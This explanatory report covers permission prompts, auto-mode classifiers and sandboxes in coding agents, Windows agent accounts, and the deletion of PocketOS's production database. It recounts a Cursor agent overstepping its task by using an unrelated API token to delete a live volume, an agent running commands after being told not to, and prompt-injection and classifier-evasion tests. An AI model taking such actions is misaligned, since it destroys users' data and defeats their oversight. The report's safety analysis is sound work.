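Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and 62 per cent of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 97 per cent approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all of them concerned harmless commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. But users also reject plans when they want changes, so a rejection need not mean that they spotted a danger.

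A better test is to plant a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

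| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have added almost nothing in this study, because the testers stopped only 6 of those 116. The testers' rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

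If an agent proposes ten dangerous commands and the classifier misses 11 per cent of such commands independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69 per cent. At the testers' miss rate, at least one would almost certainly get through. Real misses are probably not independent, since a classifier that misses one command is likely to miss a similar one. For ten near-identical commands, that would lower the chance of any getting through, but if one did, several would. The calculation does not account for how often an agent proposes something dangerous, which for most sessions may be never.

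Anthropic commissioned the study, and one of its product decisions depended on the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong click did them no harm, and a developer with a live customer database would presumably read the prompts more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the task, which should make them easier to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. The March cases, with their 17 per cent miss rate, are closer to what happens when an agent oversteps while trying to help. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for these problems to explain easily. The study is good evidence that people in a long session click through prompts, but much weaker evidence of how auto mode compares with a careful owner.

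Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among all respondents, 21 per cent often did so when an agent asked to read passwords and other sensitive files. Approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). These are self-reports from volunteers and paid participants, and do not show how often a dangerous command got through. Only 20 per cent of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so in a dispute many would have only the harness's own record.

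Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Of the sessions run with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those run in auto mode. This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users had chosen their own modes, and those who chose auto may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could look quite different across all sessions if the safety systems flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other.

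Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. With the checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, so the test could show little about whether auto mode added protection. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into either company's, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

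Another outside firm, Apollo Research, had more success against the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier at first missed 12 per cent of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

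### Codex, Gemini CLI and Aider

Codex relies more on the operating system. As described earlier, its default sandbox limits writes to the project folder and blocks the network, and commands within those limits run without a prompt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex recommends this setup only for folders under version control, where edits are easier to undo, and suggests read-only access elsewhere. Even within the project, the agent cannot write to the folders that hold the version history and Codex's settings. Bolin (2026) confirms in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that the sandbox was still in place on macOS, Linux and Windows in November.

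By default, the user must approve any command that needs to go beyond the sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which lets a second agent decide instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, the original agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask a person in 3.

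In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, close to the 89 per cent in Anthropic's study, although the two sets of cases are not comparable. The products differ more in what happens when the reviewer wrongly approves a command. Codex sends its reviewer only the small share of actions that leave the sandbox, and everything else stays confined even without review. In Claude Code, a command that gets past the classifier runs with all the user's permissions unless the user has turned on the sandbox. But OpenAI notes that Codex's Auto-review does not check actions the sandbox already allows, so a destructive command inside the project folder gets no review.

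For unattended runs, OpenAI recommends keeping the sandbox and turning off the prompts, so that the agent works within fixed limits. Codex ends an Auto-review run after repeated refusals, as Claude Code once did with unattended runs. Users can remove both the sandbox and the prompts with an option nicknamed `--yolo`, but administrators can forbid it. OpenAI forbids it for its own staff, according to *Running Codex safely*.

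Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, also has a mode that approves every action. According to its settings page, users can turn this mode on only when they start the program and cannot save it as a default. This is a small obstacle, since anyone can put the option in a script. But someone who turns off the prompts for one risky job will get them back the next time they start the program normally, while someone who saved bypassPermissions in Claude Code will not.

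Aider, an open-source coding agent, has a `--yes-always` option that answers its confirmation questions automatically. OpenOxide's *Permissions*, a reading of several agents' source code, found that the automatic answer is "no" for shell commands. Aider can create and edit files with nobody present, but a person has to approve each shell command the model suggests, such as one to install a missing package. It can still run a project's tests after its edits and try to fix any errors unattended, because those steps do not go through the shell-command check. Of the four agents, only Aider has a general approval option that excludes the most dangerous kind of action.

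### The dispute over defaults

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that frequent prompts make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated users who switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they do not understand. One configuration file they found always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody was checking the agent's actions, though prompts might not have prevented the damage. These modes approved everything, so the cases provide little evidence about the kind of automatic review that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer.

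The main objection to automatic approval is that it takes the decision away from the person whose files are at risk. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for offering a choice between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that users may have little control over. Claude Code users have more control than this suggests, because they can add their own prohibitions and exceptions, but few are likely to do so. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026), who had used auto mode by choice for months, still objected to treating the new default as the same thing, because it also applies to people who have never considered whether they want it.

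This affects the vendor's position after an accident. If ana approved `rm reports/2024.csv` in Manual mode, the vendor could point to the click, although Anthropic's own study suggests that such a click was often weak evidence of a considered decision. In auto mode, ana made no decision about that command, and the vendor's own classifier allowed it. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that users review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto follows that advice and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That may be fair to an engineer who knows when to change modes, but it is harder to apply to someone who installed the program last week and left the settings alone.

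A third position is that the prompts were bad and vendors gave up on them too early. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine even if the script is dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly says that the prompts people get most often show a bare command on one line, while file edits and plans come with more informative displays. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look, though these developers may be more careful in general.

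Better prompts would also have to be less frequent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every unnecessary prompt uses up attention that the user will need for a dangerous action, so a system that asks for approval 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. Deciding which actions need a prompt is difficult. Reviewers in that study agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, so any classifier that picks out the risky ones will be wrong by somebody's standard.

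The programmer Simon Willison accepts the case against constant prompts but does not accept that a classifier is enough. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, stresses the 11 per cent that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for an outside software package tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals all the data it can reach. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

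His example exposes a gap in Anthropic's comparison. In the August evidence, Anthropic compares auto mode with careless approval of prompts and, in one test, with no checks at all. The evidence is convincing that auto mode beats careless approval, but it does not include a comparison with a sandbox that is on by default and has a classifier reviewing requests to leave it, which is roughly what Codex offers with Auto-review. Anthropic says it does not rely on its sandbox because each new capability needs configuring. That is a real drawback, but in OpenAI's illustration about 93 per cent of actions never had to leave the sandbox. Claude Code's users can already combine its sandbox with auto mode, but Anthropic changed the default for only one of them.

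## Separate accounts for agents in Windows

A sandbox limits what an agent's command can do, but the command usually still runs under the user's account. If Claude Code deletes a file on ana's laptop, Windows attributes the deletion to ana. In October 2025, Microsoft announced a design for Windows 11 that gives an agent its own account.

File permissions and the security log in Windows already work by account, so neither can distinguish ana from an agent that shares hers. If the agent has its own account, ana can share a folder with it as she would with a colleague, and an administrator can disable the agent without locking ana out. Windows also writes the log entry itself, so the entry does not depend on what the harness records.

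### From the setting to the agent's desktop

The first agent to use the design was Copilot Actions, which works by clicking, typing and scrolling in ordinary programs. In November 2025, Microsoft began releasing it to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows.

Windows can create accounts and workspaces for agents only when a setting called "Experimental agentic features" is on. The setting itself contains no AI. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), it is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the machine.

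Windows gives the agent a standard account, which has no administrator rights. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the programs Copilot Actions operates run under this account, not that of the logged-on user.

The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Ana can keep writing an email on her desktop while the agent opens programs on the other one, and the agent has only a limited view of what she is doing. Windows treats the agent much like a second user, so anyone who tries to shut down the PC while Copilot is busy may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

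The agent's account cannot open ana's personal files outside six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to all six. Test versions from December 2025 ask the user for consent, and each agent has a settings page with the choices "always", "ask every time" and "never". Each choice covers all six folders together, so ana cannot let an agent tidy `Documents\reports` without also letting it change her photographs. The agent can also use folders and programs open to every user of the machine.

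Windows can also isolate connectors, the tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol. By default, a connector in Windows' own registry runs in a separate session under an agent account. According to Microsoft's documentation, it cannot directly reach the user's credentials, settings or open windows, and it needs permission to reach the user's files. It can reach the internet, however, so a connector that followed hostile instructions could presumably send out anything ana had shared with it. Permission also goes to the application that uses the connectors, so if ana grants file access because one connector needs it, every other connector in that application gets it too.

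Company administrators can control these features through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing computers, and Group Policy, the older Windows equivalent. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes policies that let them turn workspaces and connectors on or off and choose looser security for some machines, such as developers' computers. VentureBeat reported that administrators would also get event logs listing every use of a connector and every error.

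### The same deletion in the Windows security log

Suppose ana keeps her reports in her Documents folder and `2024.csv` disappears. If an administrator has turned on auditing for the folder, Windows can record the deletion as event 4663, an attempt to access a file. The table shows the event's main fields for three versions of the deletion, all done by clicking in File Explorer. The values are invented.

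| Field | Ana deletes the file | An agent in ana's account deletes it | An agent with its own account deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | ana | ana | agent-01 |
| Logon ID | 0x3A1F2 | 0x3A1F2 | 0x9C40E |
| Object name | `C:\Users\ana\Documents\reports\2024.csv` | The same | The same |
| Process name | `explorer.exe` | `explorer.exe` | `explorer.exe` |
| Access | DELETE | DELETE | DELETE |

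The first two columns are identical. In the third, the account name identifies the agent, and an auditor can use the logon ID, a number Windows assigns to each sign-in, to find the entry for the start of the agent's session. If a coding agent running in ana's account had deleted the file by command, the process name would probably have been `powershell.exe`, which would be a clue but not proof because ana can use PowerShell too.

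The third entry, like the older tools' logs, leaves out what the agent had read. The separate account lets an auditor tell the agent's actions from the user's, but the auditor needs the transcript to learn more.

The account name in the log could also be misleading. Microsoft lets users take over from the agent in the agent's workspace, where programs run under the agent's account. If ana took over and deleted the file herself, the log would presumably show the agent's account unless Windows recorded the takeover separately.

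This log is harder to alter than a transcript in ana's home folder because a standard user cannot edit it. An administrator, who on a home computer is often ana herself, can clear the log, but Windows then records that someone cleared it.

### Microsoft's principles

Under four principles Microsoft published in October 2025, agents should have accounts separate from the user's, start with limited privileges, be signed by a trusted source so that Windows can block bad ones, and handle personal data only for clearly defined purposes.

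Microsoft's support page for the setting has a section headed "non-repudiation", a security term for making it hard to deny an action later. The stated goal is that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". Agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log".

This last principle implies that Windows can check the agent's own log against a second record. If a harness left out a deletion or reported it wrongly, the two would differ. A second record would be a considerable improvement on the session files described so far, where the harness's account is often the only one.

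Microsoft also wants only an agent's owner to control it, with no special access for administrators or system processes. This matters for evidence as well as privacy, because if an administrator could run programs under the agent's account, an entry with the agent's name would be much weaker evidence that the agent had acted.

The preview falls short of some of these principles. Microsoft aims to have users approve every action, but Copilot Actions asks for additional approval only for some sensitive steps. Privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but the "always" option gives an agent access to six folders with no stated end date. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and says it will add stricter rules for agent accounts.

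### What had shipped by late 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that a program may use, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms of isolation. Session isolation, like the agent workspace, gives the agent a distinct account, and Windows attributes everything in the container to that identity. Process isolation keeps the agent in the user's environment but restricts what it can reach.

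Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is fast, and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, already uses it. Microsoft therefore steers the agents most likely to run `rm` on a developer's files towards a form of isolation that does not give them a separate account.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace for Copilot Actions | Experimental preview, according to a support page last updated in December 2025 |
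| MXC | Generally available on Windows 11 since October 2026 |
| Session isolation with a distinct account | Announced as an early preview in June 2026, for non-interactive sessions first; now listed among the options for developers |
| Telling agent from user through Entra, Microsoft's identity service | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Control of local agents through Intune | In preview in November 2026 |
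| Tamper-evident audit log | A stated aim |

The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, presents containment as available and the Entra feature as still to come. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Intune policies for MXC's process containers were also due "soon". Burgerhout (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that by mid-November Intune could, only in preview, find agents on company computers and mark a machine with an unapproved agent as noncompliant.

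Microsoft's emphasis has also changed. An earlier developer page, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, introduced the agent workspace and an "Agent ID" for auditing, whereas the current page is built around MXC. Microsoft now seems to treat the separate account as one option among several rather than the general rule for agents.

Microsoft has shown the least progress on the tamper-evident log. In November 2025, the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, told VentureBeat that an "auditability log" was part of the workspace's design, and in its June announcement Microsoft promised "full auditability" for session isolation. Neither statement described a way to detect altered entries, and an ordinary event log can be useful for an audit without one.

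### Agents in the user's own session

If ana opens a terminal and starts Claude Code, the experimental setting has no effect, and the agent runs as ana. The same is true of any agent started this way unless its vendor has built in some separation.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session while its processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". Windows attaches a token to each process to record its account and rights. A tag on the token could identify a command as the agent's even though it ran under ana's account. Tagging suits coding agents better than a separate account because they keep the rights they need. But it works only for agents set up to use it, and the document does not specify whether the tag appears in the ordinary security log.

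If the log records the deletion under the agent's account, an auditor therefore has good evidence that ana did not delete the file from her own desktop. But as long as any agent on the machine can run as ana, an entry under her account is weak evidence that she deleted it. Separate accounts could even make mistakes more likely, because an employer who knows that Windows gives agents their own accounts may assume that ana did everything logged under her name.

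The log could also show the same agent under two accounts. If the agent changes a file through one of Windows' contained connectors, the log would show an agent account, but if it runs a shell command in the same session, the log would show ana's account.

### Shared accounts and missing rights

Microsoft's design gives each agent its own account because a shared one hides which agent acted. Codex, for example, uses two Windows accounts for sandboxed commands. If ana has two Codex sessions open and both can use the network, they share an account, so the account name shows that Codex deleted a file but not which session did. An auditor would have to match process numbers and times with the session records. Even with one account per agent, somebody has to record which agent held which account.

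A separate account also makes an agent less useful. Developers want an agent to run their tools, upload code and query databases, and much of this depends on keys in their home folders that the agent's account cannot read. The agent also cannot use programs installed only for ana. She could give it its own key for each service, which would also let those services distinguish it from her, but somebody would have to set up and maintain every key. Copying her own key into a shared folder would be easier, but the remote service could then not distinguish the agent from ana, and the agent would have all of her rights there.

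Microsoft's October announcement gives an example in which a separate account is unnecessary for safety. A coding agent updating a website needs to change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but should not be able to change the configuration. An MXC policy can enforce this while the agent runs in the developer's session, but it would not by itself identify the agent as the author of the changes it is allowed to make. A vendor that limits what an agent can do may therefore still leave the user unable to show who did what.

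The case for a separate account is strong when an agent runs unattended, because nobody needs to share a desktop with it and companies have long given unattended software robots their own accounts. For a coding agent working alongside its user, reliable tags are probably the more realistic demand. Vendors don't need to wait for Microsoft in either case, since OpenAI created Codex's accounts with features Windows already had.

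### macOS and Linux

macOS and the main Linux distributions do not appear to have a built-in equivalent of the Windows feature, which creates an account for each agent and asks which folders to share. An administrator can still run an agent under its own account on either system, as Linux servers have done with web servers and databases for decades, but has to create the account, set the file permissions and start the agent under it.

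Linux has one advantage for attribution because its optional audit system can record both the account a command ran under and the account that originally logged in. The login account normally stays the same in the record when a user switches accounts. If a user named `ana` started an agent under an account named `agent`, the entry for a deletion could show `agent` as the account that acted and `ana` as the account that had logged in. If the agent ran directly as `ana`, both fields would contain her name.

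MXC may eventually extend some of Microsoft's limits to Linux and macOS. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Microsoft expected the same policy format to work on both, although macOS support was experimental. At that stage, Microsoft warned developers not to treat MXC profiles as security boundaries, and MXC could not yet filter outgoing network traffic. The separate accounts come from Windows sessions, so a shared policy format alone would not bring them to a Mac.

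## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

A separate Windows account identifies an agent only on the machine where it runs, and a remote server still receives only the user's key. An agent in the code editor Cursor used such a key to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Cursor was the vendor, PocketOS was the deployer, Anthropic provided the Claude Opus 4.6 model, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

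### From a failed credential to a missing database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk.

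To do that it needed an API token, a string that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line program could add and remove web domains. The agent used `curl`, an ordinary command-line tool, to send a web request containing the token and the instruction `volumeDelete`. Railway's server immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. Crane says this took nine seconds but does not say when he started counting.

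The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had lost their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

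Railway recovered the data on Sunday. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), both men said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

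### The token within the agent's reach

The agent needed the token to send the request, so its access to files is the earliest point at which a different design might have prevented the deletion. Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood on 10 May, two weeks after the deletion, says that the agent can read files without approval and that users can hide files by listing them. Users therefore have to remember where every credential is, and a developer who has forgotten about a token in an old file will not think to hide it.

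PocketOS chose to keep the token there, and The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, criticised the company for it. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete a production volume. That is a fair complaint against Railway, but even a token that could only change domains could have taken a customer's site offline.

Cursor has since added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before it reads anything outside the project folder. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates the change to 1 October 2026. The setting could have helped PocketOS only if the token was stored outside that folder. The Daily WTF thought the token was in the company's code, which the agent could still have read without asking.

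### The command that should have needed approval

If Cursor's defaults in April were those it documented in May, the request should not have gone out without the user noticing. Cursor's *Terminal* describes a sandbox that blocked network access by default. Even with network access on, Railway's address was not among the sites allowed by default. A command could run outside the sandbox only if the user approved it, had already put it on a list of exceptions, or had chosen "Run Everything" mode.

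Somebody may therefore have approved the command, an earlier change to the settings may have let it through, or Cursor's protection may have failed. Crane does not mention which mode Cursor was in. A user of Railway's forum, document8n, repeated an unconfirmed claim in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that Cursor was in plan mode, which should have kept the agent from changing anything.

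Crane still blames Cursor, citing its advertised "Destructive Guardrails" and a bug it acknowledged in December 2025, in which an agent kept running commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The earlier bug makes a failure in April more plausible but does not show that one occurred. His argument about written instructions is stronger. PocketOS had put safety rules in its project configuration and was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so neither a missing rule nor a cheap model explains the deletion. Such rules are only text that the model reads, and the harness does not enforce them.

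ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. On 29 May, Cursor changed its recommended default to a mode in which a classifier reviews commands that cannot run in the sandbox, but it has not presented this as a response to the PocketOS deletion.

### What Railway's server allowed

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's response on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had three main kinds of token. An account token, the kind PocketOS had, gives access to everything its owner can access. A workspace token gives access to one team's projects, and a project token gives access to a single project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging.

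Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed", though he concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But Crane wanted this token for managing domains, presumably those of the live service, and Abdelwahab describes all three kinds of token by where they work rather than what they can do. A token limited to the production environment might still have deleted the production database. Railway also offers OAuth, a login system. According to Railway's *Public API*, OAuth lets the user approve particular permissions. It is meant for applications that act on a user's behalf, and someone who needs a token for a command-line program would not naturally look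 there.

The server did not require confirmation either. Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent could look up the name and type it, although seeing the name might make the model less likely to mistake one volume for another. A message to the owner's phone would be an obstacle to the agent, but it would also hold up the automatic deployment scripts that Abdelwahab says depend on the server carrying out authenticated requests.

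Railway chose to delay deletion instead. Anyone who deleted a volume from its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the API took effect at once. *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, includes a reply, apparently from Railway's staff, that gives the same explanation. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API requests too. This seems the better remedy, because it works whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent, and whether or not anybody reads a prompt. It depends on someone noticing the deletion within 48 hours, but Crane noticed within minutes.

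Crane also objects that Railway was promoting a connector for AI agents the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab answers that the connector uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the agent at PocketOS did not use the connector, and an agent that finds a more powerful token in a file can bypass any connector, however well built.

### Backups on the same volume

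Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume itself, so they could be used to restore damaged data but not to recover from the loss of the volume. Before the incident, a customer, tlonny, had asked about this danger on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, fearing an accidental wipe of the production volume. Railway's documentation warned of the danger, but Crane found the warning too late. On 4 December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

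Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fire or hardware failure. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website, and Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. He does not explain why Railway, which had off-site copies, could not tell PocketOS for more than 30 hours that the data might be recoverable.

The customer could also have kept a recent copy with another provider. This would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have cut the disruption from two days to perhaps a few hours. Railway now advises customers to keep their own database exports alongside volume backups.

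### Which records support the account

Crane and Railway agree that the request to delete the volume used PocketOS's token and that the server carried it out. Railway has not published its log, but this part of the story is fairly secure. Railway had a commercial reason to dispute it if the log showed otherwise, and instead admitted that its API had offered no way to undo the deletion. Almost all the evidence for what happened on PocketOS's side comes from Crane.

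| Question | Record that could answer it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Which request deleted the volume, and with which token? | Railway's server log | The command, as both companies print it |
| Where did the agent get the token? | The file reads in the transcript | Crane's description |
| Did anyone approve the command? | An approval entry in the transcript | Nothing |
| Did the model treat the volume as part of staging? | Text the model produced before the command | Its explanation afterwards |

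Abdelwahab writes that Railway's server treated the request like one from a deployment script, so the server log could show that somebody with the token asked for the deletion, but probably not whether it was an agent or Crane himself. Abdelwahab states as a fact that an agent sent the request, presumably because Crane said so.

The transcript would connect the request to the agent. It should contain the task as the user set it, the file with the token, the `curl` command and the server's reply, in that order. An investigator could then match the command with Railway's log by its time and the volume's identifier. Crane has published the command and the agent's later explanation but not the transcript. The many news reports add little evidence, since most of them retell his post, and ABC's wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

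### The agent's explanation of itself

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply begins by quoting what seems to be one of the agent's rules, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and states that the agent broke it. According to the reply, the agent guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and didn't check whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane calls the reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines called it a confession.

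Some claims in the reply can be checked against a complete transcript, so they add nothing to it. The reply states that Crane never asked for a deletion, and his messages would show whether that is true. It also states that the agent had not read Railway's documentation, and the tool calls would show whether the agent had opened it.

The guess is different because it is a claim about why the model produced the command. A model has no separate memory of that moment and can answer only from the conversation, which by then contained the safety rules, the deletion and a question from the person whose data was deleted. A confession fits that text well, whether or not it describes what led to the command. Another model that had deleted nothing could probably have written a similar confession from the same conversation.

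Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* treats the reply as the output of an obsequious chatbot, and Futurism warns that Crane's account is not entirely reliable because it relies so heavily on the model's self-diagnosis.

In one of its admissions, the agent said it had broken a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it did. The rule forbids running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a version-control program, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request. The agent argued that deleting a database is far worse than the git commands in the rule. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but an auditor who checked the action against the wording would find no violation.

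Anything the model wrote about the volume before it ran the command would be better evidence than its later explanation. That earlier text might still misstate the cause, but neither the outcome nor Crane's question could have influenced it. The later explanation is useful mainly for deciding what to investigate, such as whether staging and production shared a volume, which Crane's post does not settle.

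### Agents that malware started

The agent at PocketOS was at least working on a task its user had given it, but in August 2025, malware started agents that developers had installed for their own use. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, an account from the makers of the programming tool Nx, that attackers stole a publishing token and put malicious versions of Nx on a public software registry for four hours. These versions searched developers' machines for sensitive data and uploaded it to public pages on GitHub. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) reported in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that the malware used command-line agents, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search.

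Malware that runs under a developer's account can start an agent, write its instructions and choose a mode that never asks for approval. Gemini CLI makes users select that mode at every start, but this doesn't protect them, because the malware can select it too. A ban on the mode that only an administrator can lift would be stronger, as would a confirmation that another program cannot supply. Neither would stop the malware from reading the files itself, since it already has the developer's rights, but both would make it harder for the malware to use the agent for the search.

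An attack of this kind also makes it harder to tell who instructed the agent. The harness would normally record the malware's instructions in the same place as a user's requests, so someone who later read the transcript could conclude that the developer had asked the agent to look for the passwords.

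## Anthropic's session records for Claude Code and Cowork

An investigator could have checked the founder's account of the deletion if someone other than PocketOS had held a copy of the agent's transcript. Anthropic now keeps copies of transcripts for some customers of Claude Code and of Cowork, its agent for general office work. At the start of 2026, companies that used Cowork had much less evidence of what the agent had done.

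### Cowork's logging gap

Cowork can run on Anthropic's servers or on the user's computer, where its code runs inside a virtual machine. In late March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, a service through which companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. The conversation history was stored only on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it.

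Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But Cowork was on by default, so a company that missed this advice could have had Cowork enabled without an audit trail. Telemetry was available, but Anthropic warned that it did not replace audit logging.

On 11 August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta feature that lets Enterprise customers retrieve session transcripts from both products. The late-November version of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* confirms that the Compliance API now captures Cowork sessions. It replaces the old advice with an explanation of how to bring local sessions under an agreement for US health-privacy law.

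The gap has closed only for Enterprise customers. A company on the Team plan still depends on telemetry and the files on its employees' computers. Anthropic does not say on the help page whether audit logs and data exports now include Cowork. The audit log would add little, since it is a downloadable list of organisation events without the content of chats or files, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*. The new transcripts also leave out any session that ended before Anthropic began capturing sessions for the customer's organisation, so they are unlikely to help in a dispute about a Cowork session from March.

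### Three records and who controls them

A session can now leave a transcript on the user's disk, telemetry in the organisation's systems and a transcript on Anthropic's servers. The table covers sessions that run on the user's machine.

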